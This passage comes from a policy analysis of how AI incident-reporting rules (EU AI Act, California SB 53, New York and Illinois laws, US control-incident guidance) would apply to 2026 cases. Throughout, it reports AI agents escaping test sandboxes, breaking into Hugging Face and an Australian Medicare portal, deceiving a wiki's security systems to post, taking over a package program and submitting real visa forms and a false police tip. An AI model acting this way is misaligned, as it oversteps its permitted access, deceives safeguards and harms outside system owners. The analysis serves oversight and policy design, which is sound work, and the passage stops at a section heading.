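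The draft guidance would in any case be a poor model for agents. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objects that the guidance assumes one system causes one failure on one occasion. Many small actions by many agents can add up to something serious. The German wiki is a mild example. No single edit would have been worth reporting, but researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, an average of fewer than five each (ABC Color, *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web*, 2026).

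OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to demonstrate compliance, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Signatories agree to track, document, report and correct serious incidents throughout a model's life, including before its release. The Future of Life Institute says they must also look for incidents in media reports and research papers, and give outsiders a way to report them.

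The code's coverage of unreleased models matters because lawyers and politicians disagree about whether the Act covers them. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator Brando Benifei, argue that the Act does not apply during research, testing or development. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that this exemption does not extend to tests under real-world conditions, which raises the question of whether a sandboxed test counts as a real-world test if the agent escapes.

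A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This reading covers intrusions into European companies' systems, but not an escape that reaches nobody, and perhaps not an intrusion that affects only people outside Europe. According to Punto Informatico, this broad reading could trigger the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

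### The US agencies' control incident

Under the October guidance from NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits. Hoefer emphasises that an incident counts as one whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer.

The agencies' examples go well beyond hacking. National Law Review lists an agent that contacts outsiders or makes payments without authorisation, operates physical machinery improperly, or exploits a weakness caused by human error. A control near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

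The new definition covers an agent that breaks out of its sandbox but does no damage. The category for misuse and malfunction in NIST's earlier *AI incident response sketching problem space* required harm, so it would not have covered that case.

The federal agencies' new definition is broad but creates no legal duty to report. According to The Vanguard USA, the guidance asks organisations to meet any reporting requirements that already apply to them and to voluntarily share details of control incidents and near misses with NIST and the National Security Agency. California does require reporting, but only under a very narrow definition.

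### Four cases under the definitions

The table applies each definition to four of the 2026 cases. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, so their column shows the result if they had been.

| Case | California SB 53 | New York and Illinois | EU AI Act | US control incident (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | No, according to state officials | Probably not | Doubtful, though OpenAI reported it | Yes |
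| Medicare statistics portal | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Probably |
| German wiki | Probably not | Probably not | Doubtful, though OpenAI reported it | Probably |
| US visa forms | No | No | Probably not | Probably |

GovAI's September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, reports that California officials said the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold. This is unsurprising, since the intrusion is not known to have injured anyone and nobody has suggested damage near $1 billion. The deception clause offers the best argument that the intrusion met the threshold, because the agents bypassed OpenAI's controls. But an agent can bypass a control without deceiving anyone, and the deception would also have to show a greater risk of catastrophe. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly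 met the definition.

Legal commentators disagree about whether the EU definition covers the Hugging Face intrusion. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, a Lawfare article, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta cite that article in support of a different conclusion, that the definition arguably excludes the intrusion because it caused none of the listed harms. The Commission's guidelines favour Bastians and Herbosch, since the intrusion was plainly a cybersecurity breach, but a court need not follow the guidelines. Even on the broader view, the duty to report might depend on details that a developer may not know when it has to decide, such as whether the agents reached personal data.

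The Medicare portal belongs to the Australian government. The case has no known effect on the EU market, so it falls outside even the Commission's broad reading of the Act. It probably counts as a control incident, because entering a government system is significant and OpenAI has treated the entry as a breach and apologised for it. The remaining doubt is about exactly what the agent's instructions allowed.

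The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* reports that the agents were allowed to read the wiki but not to post on it, and that they deceived its security systems so that they could post. That looks like a control incident. California's deception clause fits less well, because it applies only when a model deceives its own developer, and here the agents deceived somebody else's website. OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report, but a cautious company may report an event without being obliged to.

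None of the 20 visa applications was processed, and the State Department said its systems were never compromised, so the incident seems to have caused no harm covered by the California or EU definitions. Hoefer thinks the case looks much like a control incident, because the model had instructions to use a practice form but submitted the real one. A developer could still argue that 20 incomplete forms were not "significant".

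### What the AI Office has asked so far

The Commission's dealings with OpenAI show how the EU definition works in practice. Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. The requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

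On 7 September a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had also reported the wiki episode. According to ABC Color, he would not say when the report had arrived, so it is unclear whether OpenAI told the Commission before the researchers published on 4 September.

By October the Commission considered the information the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Hardwareluxx, which relied on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said it had asked how many incidents there had been, how many had occurred in Europe and which models were involved, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports.

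Virkkunen said in November that requests for information come first and that an investigation is a possible next step. But several news reports call the matter an investigation, and Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office has opened one. The Commission had announced no finding that either company broke the law.

Virkkunen said the companies had been filing reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She attributed this partly to developers not always knowing what their agents are doing. The definition of a reportable incident may be another reason. If developers have to report only serious harm, a missing report could mean the incident was harmless, nobody at the company noticed it, or the company noticed it and kept quiet. The Commission has had to ask companies to find out which.

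### Why damage is a poor trigger

A developer often does not know what damage its agent did. It can see in its logs that the agent copied a file, but the file's owner knows what the file contained and who could misuse it. When Hugging Face announced the July break-in, it was still checking whether the intruder had touched customer data. If a reporting duty depends on the damage, the developer has to estimate the damage before it knows whether to contact the people who could tell it what the damage was.

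Harm can also come much later than the intrusion. Suppose a criminal obtained the password file in the hospital-booking example two months after the agent copied it, then used the passwords to delete appointments. A patient who missed treatment became seriously ill. Under a harm-based rule, the intrusion might become reportable only then, when a warning could no longer help the patient. It might never become reportable if the developer argued that the criminal had caused the illness. The EU's inclusion of indirect harm weakens that argument, but it doesn't make the incident reportable any sooner.

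A harm test also leaves the estimate of harm to the party with the most to lose from a high one, and a phrase such as "serious harm to property" gives that party a lot of discretion. A conduct test depends on a question of fact, such as whether an agent logged in to another company's server, which can usually be answered from the records on both sides.

A harmless intrusion can reveal as much about a developer's containment as a damaging one, because the outcome often depends on luck. Suppose agents escape from test environments 50 times in a year, and each escape independently has a 2% chance of causing serious harm. A harm-based rule would produce one report a year on average, with a 36% chance of none. In a year with no reports, a regulator could not tell whether any agents had escaped. An event-based rule would produce 50 reports, enough to show which kinds of containment fail most often.

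On 5 July, OpenAI's staff discovered that the agents had taken over the company's package program. The takeover is not known to have harmed anyone outside OpenAI, so no harm-based rule would have covered it, but it was almost certainly a control incident. Six days later, agents entered Hugging Face. A report about the takeover could have prevented this only if it had reached someone who understood it and could delay the next evaluations.

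### GovAI's proposals on near misses and unreleased models

GovAI, a think tank that studies AI governance, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation or use by the developer's own staff.

The proposal to cover unreleased models has the stronger evidence. An executive at the security firm Mitiga, writing in TechRadar, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four laboratories disclosed between July and October, all from training or evaluations. A reporting duty that began when a model went on sale would have missed all of them. It would also exempt the models most likely to cause trouble, since laboratories may switch off models' safeguards for testing.

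Hoefer argues that a large enough collection of near misses would show which safeguards catch problems, and which kinds of behaviour look alarming in evaluations but rarely lead to harm. If a certain strange behaviour were harmless in all of 200 cases, for example, regulators and developers could stop spending time on it.

Near misses can be recorded without a law requiring developers to report them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed a hybrid system in which some reports are mandatory and others voluntary. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a similar proposal that would make reports mandatory only for events such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological or nuclear materials. Reports of near misses and operational failures would be voluntary. Under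 this proposal, reporting the Hugging Face intrusion might well have been voluntary. A tiered system therefore improves on California's only if it requires developers to report intrusions that cause little damage.

### Who has to have given permission

Event-based rules also have unclear terms. "Significant" in the federal definition could include or exclude the visa forms, and an "implicit" policy is unwritten. Supporters of harm-based rules can fairly say that replacing "serious harm" with "significant action" only shifts the dispute from which harms are serious to which actions are significant.

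"Uninstructed" is the hardest word to interpret. In Irregular's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 entered the systems of a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Anthropic could reasonably argue that the model attacked the target it was given, so no control incident occurred. An authority could also reasonably reply that the test's designers meant the attack to stay on a simulated network, and that the agencies list exploiting human error among their examples.

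The affected company had not given permission on either reading. A rule can avoid the dispute by requiring the developer to report if its agent entered a system, or took data from it, without the owner's permission. This would include intrusions that follow a prompt injection, which the federal definition leaves out. It would also be easier to apply than the term "significant", because a single unauthorised login would require a report.

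But the owner's permission is the wrong test for some of the other cases. The State Department's website and a police tip line both accept submissions from the public, and anyone could make ordinary edits to the wiki. In these cases the agent used public access for a purpose that neither its operator nor the recipient wanted. A rule that covered all four cases would need both tests. It would apply when an agent enters a system without the system owner's permission, and also when it takes uninstructed action that affects an outsider. The second test brings back some of the vagueness, but only for cases without a break-in.

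Failed attempts are also difficult to write a rule for. When Trajectory Labs' agents probed Epoch AI's website in October, they tried to insert database commands through ordinary web requests but reached no private data, according to Neely. He points out that no regulator required either organisation to publish anything. A rule limited to successful intrusions still wouldn't require it, while one that covered every attempt might require a report each time an agent guessed at a web address.

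### How many reports there would be

The disclosed incidents do not suggest that reports of intrusions would overwhelm an authority. A TechRadar article estimates that there were more than 80 unauthorised actions, compared with the 30 that laboratories disclosed, and that about half of the incidents reached an outside party. Its writer has a commercial interest in a high count. Even at that count, if half of 80 incidents over four months had needed a report, the authorities would have received about ten reports a month from four laboratories. The EU's AI Office has around 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express, though they have many other duties.

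His count may be too low, since OpenAI sent notices to more than 100 organisations, and near misses would be far more common. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 evaluation runs. If a safeguard had stopped an action outside the agent's task in one run in a thousand, this review alone would have produced about 141 reports. More agents would produce more reports, and an analyst who reads a hundred descriptions of blocked web requests may miss the one that matters. The objection about trivial reports is therefore weak for intrusions but strong for near misses.

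Developers also worry about causing alarm over tests that worked. A hacking evaluation is meant to show what a model can do, so nothing has gone wrong if an agent breaks into a simulated bank. California already exempts evaluations designed to elicit deception, and an event-based rule could also exempt any action that stayed within a simulated environment. The exemption would have to end when the agent reached a real system. Google could then report that its safety checks had worked and its model had stopped, but it would still have to report the three companies whose systems the model had entered.

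### Tiers, exemptions and confidential reports

A combination of these ideas would answer most of the objections:

- Developers would report each intrusion individually, along with each uninstructed action that affected an outsider, whatever the damage.
- They would report containment failures that affected no outsider, such as the takeover of OpenAI's package program, to an authority in confidence.
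- They would submit periodic summaries of attempts that their safeguards stopped, with a separate report for any new kind of behaviour.

The incidents involving Hugging Face, the Medicare portal, the wiki and the visa forms would each need their own report. If the pace of 2026 continued, the authority would receive perhaps a few dozen such reports a year from each large developer, and it could treat the summaries as statistics. Confidentiality would limit public alarm about failures that affected nobody.

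Developers would still sort their own incidents into tiers, and sorting was part of the problem in 2026. OpenAI treated the wiki as a research matter, though another team might have called it a security incident. A developer could describe an attack on a live website as only an attempt, or classify a new kind of behaviour as a familiar one. An authority could check a sample of the summaries against the logs, but it would need a legal right to see the logs and staff who could read them.

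Developers could also stretch the exemption for simulated tests by describing a test's purpose after seeing its result. Written records from before the test would make this harder. The Vanguard USA reports that the federal guidance already advises operators to define each agent's boundaries and permitted actions. An authority could then compare what the agent did with what its operator had written down. That comparison would have been less useful in Irregular's tests, where the evaluator's own plan contained the mistake.

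Confidential reports are the least satisfactory part, because other laboratories learn nothing from them unless the authority passes the lessons on. GovAI criticises the EU system for not requiring developers to share lessons routinely across the industry. The existing alternative is voluntary briefing. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, describes exchanges in which developers and governments agree on what is useful to share, but a developer can leave out its most embarrassing failure.

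Summaries have a similar weakness, because the warning signs of a serious incident may look routine. After a monitoring alert on 27 June, OpenAI's staff saw no need to stop the evaluation that had triggered it. The alert would probably have been one entry among many in a quarterly summary, and the authority would have received that summary after the agents had entered Hugging Face.

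## When the clock should start and how long it should run

OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face on 11 July, a monitoring tool flagged odd activity on 19 July, and investigators connected the two on 20 July. A three-day deadline for notice would have ended on 14, 22 or 23 July, depending on which event started it. In most of the 2026 cases, the possible start dates are much further apart.

### Six possible starting points

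The invented hospital-booking case shows how far apart the possible start dates can be. Suppose a monitor raised an alert on 5 March that nobody read, and the firm confirmed the intrusion from its own logs on 28 April, four days after the laboratory wrote to it. On 6 May the laboratory's managers decided that investors would want to know. By 20 May, doctors had linked a patient's illness to an appointment that a criminal had deleted using a stolen password.

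| Starting point | Date in the example | End of a 72-hour deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 3 March | 6 March |
| First suspicion (the unread alert) | 5 March | 8 March |
| Reasonable belief (the engineer finds the traces) | 14 April | 17 April |
| Confirmation | 28 April | 1 May |
| Finding that the event is material | 6 May | 9 May |
| Proof of harm | 20 May | 23 May |

The same 72 hours can end on 6 March or 78 days later. The 6 March deadline passes while the laboratory still knows nothing.

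First suspicion is too early to start the clock because many suspicions could prove false. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that OpenAI's review of its old data uses AI to flag material for people to examine. If such a system flagged 10,000 runs and one in a hundred contained a real intrusion, a duty to report every suspicion would produce 9,900 false notices.

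Starting the clock at confirmation is a flawed compromise, because a developer often cannot confirm an intrusion alone. In the example, the laboratory could not be certain until the firm had checked its logs, and the firm had no reason to check them until the laboratory wrote. A deadline that started at confirmation would have started four days after the laboratory notified the firm, too late to speed up that notice.

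The clock should start when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, the standard that already determines when a developer is considered to have learned of it. A finding of materiality depends on the developer's finances, and proof of harm may come too late to help anyone.

People can still argue about when a developer reached that point. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic published by Rep. Casar's office, members of the US Congress asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen anomalous activity, including unexpected outbound traffic, before 23 July. They also asked who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. If someone had seen such traffic in May and understood it, the time between Anthropic learning of the incident and giving notice would be two months or more instead of three days. A rule could narrow these disputes by requiring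 developers to record when each alert arrived, who read it and what they concluded.

### What the existing rules use

Under all the main reporting rules, the clock starts when the reporting organisation knows enough about an incident, rather than when the incident occurs. The rules differ in how much the organisation has to know.

| Rule | Who reports | What starts the clock | Time for the first report |
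|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The organisation responsible for the personal data | Awareness of the breach | 72 hours |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Listed companies | A finding that the incident is material | 4 business days |
| CIRCIA | Operators of critical infrastructure | Reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 72 hours |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products | Awareness of a severe incident or an exploited flaw | 24 hours |
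| California SB 53 | Frontier AI developers | Discovery | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Frontier AI developers | Learning of the incident | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | AI developers that have signed it | Awareness that the developer's model was involved | 2 to 15 days |

The GDPR has the most developed account of what it means to be aware. Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, an organisation becomes aware when it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. It may first carry out a short investigation without starting the 72-hour clock, but it must begin that investigation promptly. If an outsider presents clear evidence of a breach, the organisation is aware at once.

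This matters when an agent has entered a company's systems without the company noticing, because the company's own deadline then starts when the developer notifies it. In the hospital example, the firm heard on 24 April and would have had until 27 April to tell its data protection authority. It could have reported the theft 55 days after it happened without doing anything wrong.

The SEC's rule protects investors, so its clock starts only when the company decides that the incident is material, meaning important to investors. According to CNA, the filing has to cover the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the company. The company must decide without unreasonable delay, but the SEC sets no number of days. An intrusion that ruins a small firm could also be immaterial to an AI laboratory with billions of dollars in revenue.

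Under CIRCIA, the clock starts when a company reasonably believes a covered incident has occurred, but the deadlines bind companies only once CISA's final rule takes effect. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties have applied since September 2026. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report later.

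Fischer and Presta report that AI developers have 15 days or 24 hours to disclose an incident in California, and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The version of New York's bill that legislators first passed started the clock on the day a developer learned of an incident, or of facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one had occurred. California's clock starts when an incident is discovered, but its definition of an incident mostly requires injury. If a developer lost control of a model on 1 June and somebody was hurt on 1 August, the 15 days could not begin before 1 August.

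The EU AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice sets specific deadlines by type of harm, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 for serious damage to property. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, developers then send an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

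### The Medicare portal and the Philadelphia tip

Official documents and a police statement give firmer dates for two cases than the first press reports did. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November. According to those records, the agent entered the Medicare statistics portal early on 19 June, Australian time, which was still 18 June in the United States. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese first gave the date as 18 July, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), but that appears to have been a mistake.

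OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August and may have learned of it some days earlier, so counting from 12 August gives the latest possible deadline. The email to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, went out on 10 September, at least 29 days after OpenAI learned of the incident.

The Philadelphia case had a shorter timeline. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, an Anthropic model sent the false tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and notified the police on 7 October. A spam filter had caught the tip before any investigator saw it.

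The table is based on the assumption that each rule covers both events and sets a deadline for telling the affected party. California's report actually goes to a state office, so a developer could comply without telling the system's owner. For the SEC's rule, a further assumption is that the developer judged the event to be material on the day it learned of it.

| Clock | Medicare: last lawful day | Notice on 10 September | Philadelphia: last lawful day | Notice on 7 October |
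|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours from learning (New York, Illinois) | 15 August | 26 days late | 1 October | 6 days late |
| 15 days from discovery (California) | 27 August | 14 days late | 13 October | 6 days early |
| 4 business days from a finding of materiality (SEC) | 18 August | 23 days late | 2 October | 5 days late |

OpenAI would have missed all three deadlines. Anthropic would have comfortably met California's deadline, although the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

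The SEC dates depend entirely on the assumption about materiality. If OpenAI had found its event material on 9 September, the deadline would have been 15 September, five days after the email. More likely, neither company would have found its event material, and no deadline would have started.

### The delay before anyone knows

A 72-hour deadline from the date of learning would have helped much more in Australia than in Philadelphia. In the Australian Medicare case, 83 days passed between the agent's entry and the email, and OpenAI did not know for up to 54 of them. The deadline would have cut the total to at most 57 days. In Philadelphia, Anthropic did not know for 72 of the 81 days, so the same deadline would have shortened the total by only six days.

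A deadline for the developer does not prevent delays by the recipient. Services Australia found OpenAI's email in its public inbox almost 36 hours after it arrived. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September, five and a half days after the email arrived. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear until 19 September.

Still, 26 days is a substantial reduction in the delay. If Services Australia had received the email on 15 August and reacted just as quickly, the portal would have been offline by about 20 August. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the email. When a victim has noticed nothing, a reporting rule can directly shorten only the time the developer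 takes to notify the victim after discovering the breach.

### Why a fixed limit from the date of learning

The main practical advantage of a fixed limit is that outsiders can check whether an organisation met it. Services Australia, the agency that received OpenAI's late email, has been late with many notices about its own breaches of personal data. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports a federal audit of 165 such notices sent over seven financial years. The agency sent 117 of them, or 71%, to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after becoming aware of the breach.

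The auditor could calculate this because the records held both dates. An earlier internal audit had found that the agency was not finishing its assessments of suspected breaches within the 30 days the law allows. The deadline did not make the agency act quickly, but it gave auditors a limit against which to measure its delays. Under a standard such as "without undue delay", OpenAI could have argued that 29 days was reasonable for a new kind of incident, and an auditor would have had no fixed limit to compare that with.

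Early notice also lets the affected party contain the damage, which is the main reason for having a deadline. OpenAI explained in its email that its model had made the Medicare server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password. For at least 29 days, OpenAI knew of an open hole in a government server that anyone else could have found. If the chance of a criminal finding and using such a hole were 1% a day, the total risk would be about 3% over three days, 14% over 15 days and 25% over 29 days.

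A fixed limit also removes the developer's discretion over severity, which weakens harm-based rules. Services Australia's security staff rated the Medicare incident low-impact, and a briefing for their minister found no regulatory implications. Days later the prime minister expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive. In November the prime minister described the incident as minor for personal privacy but still serious, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). A developer could easily have called the incident trivial if one government could describe it so differently.

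The right length is harder to establish than the right starting point. Seventy-two hours has become common partly by convention, and the 2026 cases show only that it is feasible. OpenAI, Trajectory Labs and Anthropic each sent notices within three days of discovery in at least one case. Anthropic's three days ran from a Friday to a Monday, so the limit can count hours rather than business days, which matters because an exposed password is just as dangerous on a weekend.

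Some events need a shorter limit. A limit of 24 hours is easier to defend than 72 if a malicious package is still available for download, stolen credentials still work, or the police may act on a false tip. The test would be whether the danger is continuing, so this need not reopen the argument about severity. A developer that is unsure could use the shorter limit.

### What breach-notification laws achieved

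American states adopted data breach notification laws at different times, so researchers can compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to test whether identity theft fell after states passed these laws. It estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

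Romanosky and colleagues cite a figure that data breaches caused at most about 35% of known identity thefts, so the reduction is modest, at roughly 2% of the total. The true effect might be larger, because people who receive a notice may be more likely to detect a theft and complain about it. It might also be smaller, because states that passed laws early may have taken other measures against identity theft at the same time.

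For AI incidents, the study is evidence that telling victims does some good, but weak evidence about deadlines. It compared states with and without a notification law, and most of the laws required notice without unreasonable delay rather than within a set number of days. The notices also went to consumers, who can do less with them than companies can. A consumer who learns that a shop has lost her card number can watch her bank statements, while a company that learns an agent has entered its server can close the hole and change every password the same day. Notice should therefore prevent a larger share of the harm when the recipient is a company with security staff, though no comparable study has tested this.

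### Premature notices and unfinished investigations

Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more facts first. Developers have good reason to worry about sending false notices. One might lead a hospital to shut down a booking system unnecessarily, and a company that receives several may stop reading them.

But the wait did little to reduce Australia's confusion. At least 29 days of work had produced an email of a few paragraphs, which the recipient still had to check for itself. Services Australia needed until 15 September to confirm that the vulnerability existed, and the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September.

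How certain a developer should be before warning the recipient depends on the costs of a false alarm and of a missed intrusion. Suppose a false alarm costs the recipient $20,000 in staff time, and a real intrusion costs it $500,000 more if nobody warns it. A warning is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real intrusion exceeds 4%. An automatic flag that is right once in a hundred times falls below that threshold, while the engineer's discovery in the hospital example is far above it. Reasonable belief requires much more than a 4% chance, so it is a cautious place to start the clock if these costs are roughly right.

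Staged reports make early notice less risky. The first notice can be a few lines long and marked as unconfirmed. It should describe what the developer believes its agent did and when, list any credentials or addresses the agent used, and name a person to call. A fuller account can follow within 15 days, with regular updates after that and a final report once the investigation ends. The GDPR allows organisations to supply information in phases, and the EU's code of practice and the Cyber Resilience Act separate a quick first report from a complete one.

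Under this scheme, OpenAI would have sent its first notice about Medicare by 15 August and a fuller account by 27 August, two weeks before the email it actually sent. It would also have had to correct any errors in the first notice. The company seems able to afford the extra work, since by its own account it was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing its old data.

An early notice would not usually disrupt the investigation by tipping off the intruder, because a developer whose own agent broke in can stop the agent and preserve its logs. The risk is greater when criminals break into a company, and the police sometimes ask the company to keep quiet so that the intruders do not realise anyone is watching and destroy the evidence. The recipient of a notice might publicise the incident before the developer is ready, but in Australia, staff in the minister's office wondered whether OpenAI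 would go public first. The agency's security chief wanted an agreement that neither side would do so alone. A short deadline for private notice is compatible with a later, agreed date for publication.

Delay is reasonable in a few cases, such as when an authority needs an incident kept secret to protect a criminal inquiry or national security. The SEC's rule offers a model, since it lets the US Attorney General postpone a company's filing for an initial period of up to 30 days. Any such request should be in writing, name the authority and give an end date. If the agent has compromised the recipient's email, the developer should telephone instead of waiting. An unfinished investigation would not justify delay, nor would a plan to announce several incidents together.

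Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, raised a different difficulty in October. Some recipients prefer a deep analysis before OpenAI approaches them, he said, while others want to know as soon as the company does. Staged reports can accommodate both, because a government that prefers analysis can read the short first notice and wait for the second. If the developer reports only after finishing its analysis, a government that wanted to act at once cannot recover the weeks it lost.

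### How governments and OpenAI have moved since October

OpenAI has changed its position on sharing partial information but still has no disclosure deadline. At the Australian hearing on 6 October, Kwon said the company had learned that it is "better to inform even with partial information". He added that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports. Nine days later, Lehane said OpenAI contacts an organisation immediately once it is "confident" that it has identified something. The two statements are compatible only if OpenAI becomes confident early, while its information is still partial.

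Lehane was responding to Singapore, whose coordinating minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, said on 13 October that Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. OpenAI supported the request but did not commit to a number of hours, and said it was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one. OpenAI could agree readily because "immediately" does not specify when the clock starts. A company that investigates for 29 days and sends notice within an hour of becoming confident has given immediate notice by its own reading.

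Lehane also said that each government should choose its own deadline within a common set of standards. Differing deadlines might be awkward for a developer whose agent enters systems in five countries on the same night, unless the developer follows the shortest deadline in all five.

Australia has gone furthest towards a legal deadline. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare incident and announced a new AI safety regulator. According to Bot Mutiny, the review recommended only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that the length of the reporting period is still unclear.

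OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome mandatory reporting, and conceded that notice is currently at their discretion, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. Their support commits them to little until someone proposes a specific deadline.

The White House has softened its tone since October. Its Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials President Trump set up that month, first declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately. The group called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that it gave no means of enforcement or penalty. The group's head, Jay Clayton, then said on 17 October that it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task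 Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The group's recommendations are due by 1 February 2027, 120 days after 4 October.

By 12 November the emphasis had shifted to encouraging disclosure. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports progress on national standards for how developers report incidents, and a discussion of how operators of critical infrastructure could come forward without fear of legal consequences. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, however, officials urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months so that AI companies would report. The meeting was closed, so it is hard to tell whether officials meant to protect the developers, the operators or both.

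On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed the White House accord and agreed dates for several of its commitments. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists an external auditor by the end of December, and internal standards and a board committee meeting by the end of January. It lists no time limit for reporting incidents.

S. 5601, a bill that Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 29 September, would give the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers 72 hours to report security incidents that pose an acute national security risk. The Vanguard USA reported in October that the bill was with the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* describes other federal bills on AI incidents as stalled. Even if S. 5601 had been law, its 72-hour deadline would probably not have applied to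 the Medicare portal, the German wiki or the Philadelphia tip, because none of them posed an acute national security risk.

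## Adapting coordinated disclosure to autonomous agents

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) has one timetable: tell whoever can fix the problem, wait for the fix, then publish. When an agent breaks into a system, that timetable suits only the disclosure of any software flaw the agent used, which the vendor may want to keep quiet for weeks. It does not suit the developer's warning to the system's owner, which is due sooner under a 72-hour deadline, or anything the developer has learned about its model that every other laboratory could use.

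### One intrusion, three notices

A developer could instead treat the flaw, the intrusion and the model's behaviour separately, with a different recipient and deadline for each.

| Subject | Recipient | Clock | Content | Acceptable reason for delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | The maintainer, then organisations that need a head start | Report within 72 hours of learning of the flaw; publication with the patch, or after 45 to 90 days | How the flaw works and which versions have it | The patch is not ready |
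| Intrusion | The affected party | 72 hours from learning of the intrusion, or 24 if the danger continues | Times, accounts, files, traces to look for, whether access has ended | An authority's written request |
| Model's behaviour | Authorities, other developers and the public | Authorities within 72 hours; a first public account within 12 business days; a full one within 45 days | The task, the model, its safeguards, what it did and how often | Some details would help an attacker, or the affected party has not yet had a warning |

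The 12 business days are OpenAI's own limit for misbehaviour that needs a minor investigation. The 45 days are a judgement based on a single case, the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI published its technical report 37 days after learning of the intrusion, which it still considers the most severe unauthorised activity by its models, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026).

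Sending one of these notices should not excuse a developer from sending the others. In early July OpenAI told the maker of its package program about a flaw, but told nobody outside the company that agents had used the flaw to take over the program.

### The software flaw

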